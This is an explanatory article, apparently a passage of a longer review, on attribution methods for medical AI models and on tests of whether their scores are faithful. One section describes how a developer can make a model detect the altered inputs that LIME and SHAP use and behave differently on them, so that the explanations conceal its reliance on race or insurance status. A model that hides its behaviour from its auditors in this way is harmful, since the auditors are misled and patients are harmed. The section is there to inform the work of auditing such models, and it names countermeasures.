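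Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which choice is better. The interventional choice has a clear advantage for explaining what a model computed, because it gives no credit to an input the model ignores. But it runs the model on combinations of test results that patients almost never have, such as a normal hemoglobin with a very low hematocrit. The training data contained no such combinations, so the model's outputs for them may be erratic. The conditional choice avoids this problem, but is suited instead to measuring how informative each test result is about the model's output.

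The name "SHAP" can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional version, but simplify the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which makes it interventional. TreeSHAP has a version of each. Sarpong and Commey describe the interventional version as the current default recommendation for tabular data, with the conditional version as a supplement when inputs are inherently related.

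### How the baseline changes one patient's scores

The meningitis scores above compare the patient with someone who has neither finding. A doctor in a clinic where most patients have a fever might prefer a different comparison. For the same patient and the same combination model, four baselines give four sets of scores:

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Fever | Stiff neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
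| Fever only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stiff neck only | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half the patients have neither, half have fever only | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.575 |

All four rows are correct. Fever scores zero against a feverish baseline because both people have it, even though the patient's risk would drop sharply without it. A second baseline can also reveal a difference between models that looked alike. Against a baseline with fever only, the stiff neck scores 0.70 in the combination model and 0.45 in the additive one.

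The baseline can reverse the sign of a score. In a weighted sum with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. The fictional pneumonia model adds 0.03 to the log-odds for each year of age. A 70-year-old's age therefore scores +0.3 if the average patient is 60, and −0.3 in a nursing home where the average resident is 80. It would be true to say that her age raised her risk compared with the first group and lowered it compared with the second.

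The best baseline depends on what the doctor wants to know. A healthy person is a sensible baseline for explaining why the model classifies a patient as ill. The average patient on the ward is a sensible one for explaining why the model ranks her above the others. A similar patient just below the admission threshold could be the baseline for explaining why she crossed it.

The user must also choose which output to score. The meningitis scores divide up a probability, but many programs divide up the log-odds instead. In the additive model, the findings' effects add up only on the probability scale, so the findings would appear to interact if someone scored the log-odds.

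### LIME

Another approach is to imitate the model near one patient with a simple weighted sum, and to use the weights as scores. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the example of a flu diagnosis, in which sneezing and headache count for flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The method has five steps:

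1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognize, such as findings, words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²).
5. Fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs, using at most K of the parts.

The user chooses the parts, what replaces a removed part, the limit K, the number of copies and the width σ, which sets how quickly the weights shrink. The width can matter a great deal. The meningitis patient has only four possible copies, including the original, so the fit is easy to work out exactly. If each removed finding multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor, the combination model gets these scores:

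| Factor per removed finding | Fever | Stiff neck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

As the factor approaches zero, the scores approach 0.60 and 0.70, the drops in risk from removing each finding alone. A narrow width therefore suits a doctor who wants to know how a small change in this patient would affect the risk. For the additive model, the scores are 0.35 and 0.45 at every width, because a weighted sum fits that model perfectly.

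LIME can also show when its weighted sum fits the model poorly, which Shapley values alone do not. When all copies count equally, the best-fitting sum for the combination model gives a risk of 0.725 for the patient, compared with the model's actual output of 0.85, and −0.075 for someone with neither finding. A negative risk is impossible, so the expert can see that the fit is poor. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the patient, and they suggest showing users how well the sum fits.

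The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. An X-ray model that responded to overall brightness would present the same problem. For hospital records, the natural parts are the recorded variables. With clinical notes, it makes sense to keep "no history of asthma" as one part, since removing only the word "no" would reverse its meaning.

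Because the copies are random, a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitted sum gives exactly the Shapley values when it uses a particular set of weights and no limit on the number of parts. Kernel SHAP uses this result.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

An X-ray network like CheXNet has tens of thousands of inputs, too many to remove in every combination. Computing gradients is a faster method for neural networks. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter, and software can compute it for all pixels at once. Coloring each pixel by the size of its gradient produces a simple heat map, often called a saliency map.

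A saliency map needs no baseline, but it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, not how much each input contributed. Suppose a network's pneumonia risk is 1 − e^(−5x), where x is how cloudy the lung looks, from 0 (clear) to 1. For a fully cloudy lung the risk is 0.993, and all of it comes from the cloudiness. Yet the gradient there is only 0.034, because the risk is already so high that a little more cloudiness barely raises it, an effect researchers call saturation.

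Gradients also depend on units. A model's predicted risk rises 1.8 times as fast per degree Celsius as per degree Fahrenheit, so a doctor learns little from comparing the raw gradients of temperature and blood pressure.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved both problems with integrated gradients. Their method starts at a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the patient's input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

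IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. In the cloudy-lung example, with a clear lung as the baseline, the score is 0.993, which is the whole difference in risk. The scores also no longer depend on the units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) notes that converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves its scores the same, as long as the patient and the baseline keep the same actual temperatures.

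In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum, and the user chooses the number of steps. Four equal steps give the cloudy lung a score of only 0.50, and a hundred give 0.97. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the integral. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the actual difference in output, and using more steps if they do not.

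Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input of 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values split the output equally between the two inputs. The researchers consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

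They also applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, using a black image as the baseline. The edges of lesions scored positive and the interiors negative. They interpreted this as the network focusing on the boundary of a lesion. But with a black baseline, each score measures the effect of a pixel being brighter than black, so a negative score could also mean that the network detects dark spots and that any brightness is evidence against them.

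### Baselines for medical images

Black is a particularly awkward baseline for medical images because black areas often have diagnostic meaning. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black image. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around the lung and appears dark on an X-ray. A network could detect the disease from that dark area, but integrated gradients would give its blackest pixels a score of zero.

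Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods in medical settings* that the baseline should be a realistic image of the same patient without the disease. They used two kinds of generative model to make such images. One compresses the patient's image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier labels the image healthy, and expands the code back into an image. The other, a diffusion model, adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering the result toward a healthy appearance, without using the classifier.

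They compared these baselines with standard ones on three kinds of image, in which experts had outlined the diseased area. The table gives the percentage of the total score that fell outside the outline:

| Baseline | Pressure recordings of the esophagus | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| White | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
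| Average over 50 training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Healthy version, compressed code | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 75 | 85 | 60 |

The healthy versions did best overall, though on chest X-rays a simple blurred copy did about as well. The improvement was largest for the esophagus, where disease can appear as an absence of normal pressure, which produces low values close to the black baseline.

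These figures measure agreement with experts, so they are evidence that the maps are more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Even with a healthy baseline, 60 to 88 percent of the score lay outside the outline. The network may have used those parts of the image, in which case a map that gave them less of the score would be less accurate. The main argument for a healthy baseline is that it helps explain why the network responds differently to this image than to a healthy one, which doctors care about. That explanation depends on the quality of the generated image. If the generative model also changes the ribs, for example, the ribs can receive a score.

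### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps are often speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a smoother heat map by scoring regions inside the network instead of pixels. The CheXNet heat maps used a method that works only for networks whose final layers have a particular structure, and Grad-CAM generalizes that method to other networks.

Grad-CAM starts from the maps of activations that a convolutional layer produces, usually the last such layer. For each map Aᵏ, it computes the gradient of the disease score y with respect to every position in the map and averages these gradients to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

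αₖ = average over positions of ∂y / ∂Aᵏ

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a layer has two maps with weights of 0.6 and −0.2. Where their activations are 2 and 1, the heat map's value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. Where the activations are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which the heat map shows as zero. Because this hides evidence against the disease, the heat map can show a doctor where the network found signs of pneumonia, but not why it ruled pneumonia out.

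The main choice is which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because it responds to the most complex patterns while still preserving their locations. However, its map is coarse, with 14 by 14 positions in the networks they describe. If an X-ray covers 42 centimeters, each position is 3 centimeters wide. A doctor may be able to see which part of the lung raised the score, but the map is too coarse for a small nodule or a thin fracture line. An earlier layer gives a finer map of simpler patterns, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that such maps were worse at distinguishing one class from another.

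Averaging the gradients can also lose information. If more activation in a map raises the disease score in the left lung and lowers it equally in the right, the average gradient is zero and the explanation omits the whole map. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the patient's data that would alter the model's conclusion, rather than scoring each input. Suppose both meningitis models raise an alert at a risk of 0.30. In the combination model, removing either finding cancels the alert, because the risk falls to 0.25 or 0.15. In the additive model, removing one finding still leaves the risk at 0.50 or 0.40, so the alert is cancelled only if both are removed. The two models therefore have different counterfactuals, even though their Shapley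 values were identical.

The user has to define "smallest", for example by deciding whether ten years of age is a bigger change than a small drop in blood pressure. The smallest change may also be medically impossible. The fictional pneumonia model recommends admitting a confused 85-year-old asthmatic with normal blood pressure, and would recommend sending her home if she were 80. This explanation describes the model correctly, but she cannot become younger. Other changes cannot happen on their own. For example, a doctor cannot correct a patient's hemoglobin while leaving her hematocrit very low. An expert can restrict the search to changes that could happen, though it may then find only a much larger change or none at all.

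Changing an input may not help the patient even when the change is possible, as with the swelling in the knee model. Paracetamol could lower the meningitis patient's fever, and with it the predicted risk, without treating the infection. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that explanations of a model have a causal meaning only if the model is causal.

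### Use on medical models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers choose a method mostly based on the type of data. For tables of patient data, Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME as the preferred methods. For image networks, they list Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and several variants of each. They describe an emerging consensus in medicine that favors using methods whose scores add up to the difference in output, reporting several methods side by side, and involving clinicians in the evaluation. However, in 2025 Geiger and colleagues still described the all-zero image as the most commonly used baseline, although it is a poor choice for many medical images.

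Cinà and colleagues argue that scores are more useful for health records than for images. When scores show that a model's output depends heavily on a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether the output is sensible. But when a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the network recognized a kidney or something else in the same place.

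Attribution is even harder for language models, and Sarpong and Commey call it largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, computing gradients for very large models takes a lot of processing power, and it is unclear whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer also depends on that text, which is not part of the patient's data.

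To make scores interpretable, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report, including the output, the baseline and the method of removing inputs. A hospital could apply it by writing, "These are interventional Shapley values for the predicted probability of sepsis, computed with TreeSHAP against 500 randomly chosen patients from the same ward." Without these details, another expert could not reproduce the scores or tell what they mean.

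### Which parts of an account the scores supply

Attribution scores help most with the inputs, one of the three parts of a complete account, because they pick out the few that mattered for one patient from dozens or thousands. But a score of zero does not prove that the model ignored an input. If fever raised the predicted risk by 0.10 in patients without a stiff neck and lowered it by 0.10 in patients with one, fever's Shapley value would be zero. The scores also don't show how the data were coded.

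These scores also give part of the reason, if the baseline is a comparison the doctor cares about. "Compared with a patient who has neither finding, the stiff neck contributed slightly more than the fever" faithfully describes the combination model. It does not explain why the model responds to a stiff neck or show whether that response makes medical sense.

The scores do not show which operations the model performed on the inputs. A second expert who knew only the starting risk of 0.05 and the scores of 0.35 and 0.45 would naturally add them, and so would predict a risk of 0.50 for the patient without fever. That is right for the additive model but twice the correct figure for the combination model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that many post-hoc explanations do not show how a model processes its variables. When Sundararajan and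 colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs "or the logic employed by the network".

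## Testing whether input scores describe the model

An attribution method produces scores for any model and any patient, even when those scores describe the model poorly, so the scores need to be tested. In many medical papers, the only test is whether a heat map highlights the area a specialist would look at, which does not show whether the model used that area.

### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

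To measure overlap, radiologists outline the disease on each image and researchers calculate how well the highlighted area matches the outline. A close match makes a heat map plausible, but not necessarily faithful. Suppose a network detects knee arthritis by reading a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heat map would highlight the corner and have no overlap with the outline, so it would score worse than an unfaithful one that highlighted the joint.

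Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heat-map methods on two sets of chest X-rays. They also tested the average of the radiologists' outlines from earlier images, using the same average for every patient. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match:

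| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image, did significantly better than the average outline. That outline contains no information about the network or the patient, so a method can get a fairly high overlap without explaining anything.

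Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten chest conditions in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). All seven were worse than the radiologists at locating disease. Grad-CAM's gap was largest for small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse maps. These results are good reasons not to use heat maps to locate disease. But a heat map that poorly matches the disease's location may still be faithful, since the network may have used other parts of the image.

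Overlap with human annotations is still a common measure of heat maps, and *Saliency-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of eight image data sets, uses it. *ViTCNN*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing diseases in women, reports that an expert found a sample of its heat maps consistent with known pathology. The paper concludes that the model relies on clinically meaningful regions, but the expert's finding does not show this. *StoneXAI-Net* (2026) cites a review of AI for kidney stones, which warned that researchers often present heat maps without quantitatively testing their fidelity.

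### Randomizing the weights

The quickest test of faithfulness is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, usually starting at the last layer and working back, and compute the heat map again. This erases what the network learned about pneumonia. If the heat map looks the same as before, the original map did not depend on what the network had learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test and applied it to several popular methods. Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Even so, ophthalmologists and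 optometrists rated Guided Backprop highly in a study that Arun and colleagues mention.

The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The shape remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the picture itself affects the map. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. A doctor who looked only at which pixels were bright could miss that the map no longer distinguished evidence for the disease from evidence against it.

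In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on data whose labels they had shuffled. The network memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives similar maps for this network and a properly trained one, its maps cannot explain how images relate to diagnoses. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM differed substantially between the two networks. The integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them as genuine.

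Arun and colleagues got different results on medical images. They passed a method if randomizing the model's weights changed the method's map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Only three of the eight methods passed on the pneumothorax images: Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and a combination of the two. XRAI failed on both sets of X-rays, although its maps overlapped best with the radiologists' outlines.

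Guided Backprop failed one version of the test and passed another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests this is because the result depends on the images. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, and one network was trained to identify the first object and another to identify the second. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps looked different for a random network. In a picture with only one object, almost any map will trace that object, so the test can make a method look worse than it is.

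Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the model's weights. A program that computed every gradient correctly and then reversed its sign would pass, even though every score would be wrong.

### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

A deletion test checks whether the inputs with the highest scores really affect the output. The tester removes pixels in order of their scores, a few at a time, and runs the model after each step. For comparison, the tester also removes pixels in random order. Here are invented results for one X-ray, with the network's predicted probability of pneumonia:

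| Pixels removed | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A low average is good in this test because it means the probability fell quickly. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a high average is good.

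The deletion test measures what Sarpong and Commey call comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls without the top inputs. The insertion test measures what they call sufficiency, which is how well the output holds up with only those inputs. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and either lung would be enough for the network to report it. A heat map that highlights only the right lung will do well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the left lung keeps the probability high.

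*AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a network that recognizes plant diseases from photographs of leaves, found something similar. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored highest gave averages of 0.356 and 0.340. Removing random pixels gave 0.225, a better result because lower averages are better in this test. The paper explains that the leaf fills most of the frame and signs of disease are spread across it, so plenty of evidence remains after one area is removed. Random removal also damages the whole picture, which may disrupt a network more than a single hole does. In the insertion test, both methods beat the random order. A lung disease that affects most of the lung could cause the same problem.

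Random order can win the other test too. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) measured how a chest X-ray network's prediction recovered as more of the image became visible. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random order | 0.683 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.594 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.493 |

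Grad-CAM and XRAI had produced more focused maps, which looked better to the researchers. They concluded that others should use the measure cautiously. That may be right, but the measure would also conflict with the researchers' visual judgment if the better-looking maps were less faithful to the model.

### What replaces a deleted pixel

As with Shapley values, the tester has to replace a removed input with something. If the tester paints removed areas black, the output may fall because an X-ray with black patches is unlike anything in the training data, even if the removed areas contained no evidence of disease.

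*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and examples that rankings of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests depend heavily on what replaces the removed inputs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found the same on breast MRI scans. When the researchers filled removed areas with a fixed brightness, the explanation methods did about as well as random removal. The methods differed more clearly when the researchers left the image unaltered and blocked the network's attention from those areas instead. A hospital that ran only the fixed-brightness test could wrongly conclude that all of its heat maps were worthless.

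The best method also varies with the task. *Position* (2026), a paper on models that read DNA, compared several methods and found that faithfulness varied considerably across methods and tasks. In one deletion test, the best-performing method altered one position in the DNA at a time and recorded the change in output. This is unsurprising, because the method is almost a deletion test itself.

### A 2026 comparison on cancer slides

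Overlap and deletion can favor different methods even on the same images. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) trained three image networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 220,026 small patches from microscope slides. Pathologists had marked the tumor on 2,847 patches. For these, da Silva measured overlap as the area that the heat map and the marking shared, divided by the total area they covered. For the deletion test, da Silva replaced the highest-scored pixels with the image's average color in 100 steps and calculated the average fall in the predicted probability of cancer.

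| Method | Overlap with pathologists (best network) | Average fall in probability (all three networks) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three ways to divide the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME with square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ matched the pathologists best, but deleting the pixels that SHAP picked out had the largest effect on the networks. A hospital that chose its method by overlap would therefore not get the one that did best on faithfulness. However, the difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP was not statistically significant, and the gap of 0.04 in the deletion test is small compared with the variation between images. The deletion ranking might also change if the pixels were replaced with something other than the average color.

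da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine use, partly because it is fast, and SHAP for uncertain cases and research. The study also found that more accurate networks produced heat maps with better overlap, and took this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned medically relevant features. With only three networks, all trained on the same collection of slides, that evidence is weak.

### Repeating the explanation after small changes

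Another test is to make a change too small to matter, such as adding a little noise to an X-ray, and compute the scores again. If the model's output stays the same but the scores change completely, a doctor cannot rely on either set of scores.

Unstable scores can still describe the model faithfully. In the additive pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, predicted risk jumps at age 67, so patients aged 66 and 68 should get noticeably different scores for age. A method that smoothed over the jump would give more stable scores but describe the model less faithfully.

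Stable scores can also be wrong. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested heat maps on networks that inspect factory products. One network's Grad-CAM maps were highly stable but did much worse in the deletion test than maps made for another network with a different method. The paper suggests that the stable maps may always have highlighted the same irrelevant region.

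A stricter version of this test retrains the whole model. Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on the pneumothorax X-rays and compared the heat maps, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. XRAI scored 0.64 and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, scored 0.18. But two equally accurate networks may use different evidence, and then faithful heat maps should differ.

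*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are closely related, a ranking that puts one above the other can't always be faithful to the model and also stay the same when the model is retrained. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect anemia twice, and by chance one version relies on hemoglobin and the other on hematocrit. A faithful ranking has to put hemoglobin first for one version and hematocrit first for the other. A ranking that stayed the same would be false for one of them, unless it left the two tied. So when a hospital retrains its model, a change in the order of such inputs doesn't necessarily mean that their medical importance has changed.

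### Comparing methods with each other

Users tend to trust an answer more if several methods give it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often find that the methods disagree. When comparing methods, they mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, because different methods' scores are on different scales.

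Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks a patient's top three inputs as glucose (raises the risk), age (raises it) and blood pressure (lowers it), and another ranks them as age (raises it), glucose (raises it) and blood pressure (raises it). The methods choose the same three inputs, but they agree on the position of only one (blood pressure) and on the direction of only two (glucose and age). No input has both the same position and the same direction, so agreement is zero by the strictest measure.

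The researchers then compared six methods on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and everyday photographs. None of the data were medical, but hospitals use the same methods. The methods often disagreed, and the disagreement tended to be worse for more complex models and for data with more inputs. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of the top words in news articles had the same rank. In photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when scoring large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

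Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tabular data, simple gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Both pairs can be correct because the first measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

In practice, few users settle disagreements that way. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they didn't know what to do. They could not always use existing tests of faithfulness. Some tests require a model whose correct explanation is already known. Another requires retraining the model without its highest-scoring inputs, which a hospital cannot do with a commercial product.

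*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that use the same unsuitable baseline can agree and both be misleading. For the cancer slides, da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods highlight. Those regions are less likely to reflect a quirk of one method, but a deletion test is still needed to show that they affect the network.

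### Planting a known shortcut

With a real model, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by training a model to use a shortcut and checking whether the explanation reveals it. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no medical bearing on the patient's condition.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, which gave the network a shortcut. To confirm that the network had learned it, they added the tag to other children's X-rays and checked that the conclusion changed to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time. They also trained normal networks, whose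 conclusions changed this way less than 10 percent of the time.

The table shows the visual similarity between heat maps, on the same scale as before. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged X-ray, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
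| Normal network on a tagged X-ray, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network compared with normal network, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that all four methods highlighted the tag when the network was using it, and they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network ignored it. A doctor who saw a bright tag on a heat map could therefore wrongly suspect that the model relied on the tag.

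The bottom row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and happens to examine X-rays without one, so no heat map can highlight it. The two networks' maps differed considerably, except with Guided Backprop, but the engineer would normally have no clean network for comparison. Even with one, the difference would prove little, because separately trained networks often produce different maps. When the shortcut was a slight blur in the background, all the methods did poorly at revealing it, even if the tester knew what to look for.

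The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), people who saw no explanations gave the shortcut network a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad heat maps gave it a 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Only one group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. People in that group had received the warning and used a different kind of explanation, which scores how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

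*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may. Even so, a heat map is most useful when the user already suspects a particular cue and looks at images that contain it.

### Explanations that a developer can manipulate

All of these tests assume that nobody built the model to hide what it uses. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can do this. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on often look unlike any real patient, so a developer can train a second model to recognize them and make the system behave differently on them.

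For example, a triage system could rank real patients by their insurance status but switch to blood pressure whenever the data look artificial. LIME and SHAP test the system mostly on artificial data, so they would report that blood pressure drives the ranking. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this on data about criminal defendants, with models that secretly used race. An ordinary deletion test might also miss the deception, because it too feeds the model altered data. A better check is to compare the system's outputs for realistic patients who differ only in insurance status. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to make LIME and SHAP more resistant to this kind of deception.

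### What correct scores cannot reveal

Suppose a method passes every test and its scores are exactly what they should be. A doctor may still draw a false conclusion from them. Consider two invented models that estimate a patient's risk from the level of potassium in the blood:

| Potassium (mmol/L) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
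| 6.0 (the patient) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give potassium a score of 0.40 in either model, because the predicted risk is 0.40 higher at the patient's level than at the baseline. A doctor might infer that lowering the patient's potassium to 5.5 would lower the predicted risk. That risk would fall to 0.40 in model A but rise to 0.60 in model B. The score is correct for both models, so the doctor cannot tell from it which one they are using. The two meningitis models with identical Shapley values had the same problem with two inputs.

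Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline output.
- The method is linear. If one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.
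- The models under consideration are varied enough to include pairs like A and B. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

With a single input, completeness alone causes the problem, because the score must equal the total change in output regardless of what happens in between. Linearity extends the problem to more inputs. If a model adds a function of potassium to a function of age, the potassium score depends only on the potassium function. Replacing model A's rising function with model B's, which rises and then falls, would leave every score unchanged.

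The theorem shows that no rule for inferring the model's behavior near a patient from the scores, such as "if the score is positive, lowering the input lowers the risk", can guarantee better results than random guessing. For example, if a rule is guaranteed to detect a behavior at least 80 percent of the time when it is present, it cannot also be guaranteed to rule out that behavior more than 20 percent of the time when it is absent. Guessing "present" at random 80 percent of the time does equally well.

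The result covers two questions that matter in medicine: whether a given change to the patient would alter the conclusion, and whether the model depends on a suspicious input. Bilodeau and colleagues also tried to answer such questions from input scores on eight data sets, and their results were close to chance.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the scores can still be informative if something else is known about the model. An expert who knows that the risk rises steadily with potassium, as in model A, can infer from a positive score that lowering potassium lowers the risk. The theorem also does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as the simple gradient. At the patient's potassium level, the gradient is +0.20 per unit in model A and −0.20 in model B, so it distinguishes the two models. But it applies only to very small changes, and it would be misleading for model B if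 treatment lowered the patient's potassium to 4.0.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem also leaves open a simpler approach, in which an expert turns the doctor's concern into a precise question and runs the model to answer it. To find out what either model outputs at a potassium level of 5.5, the expert can enter 5.5 and get the exact answer in one run. For questions about a range of patients or many combined changes, Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs can give reliable answers, with about 20,000 runs in one case. A small model can complete that many runs quickly, but a large one may take much longer.

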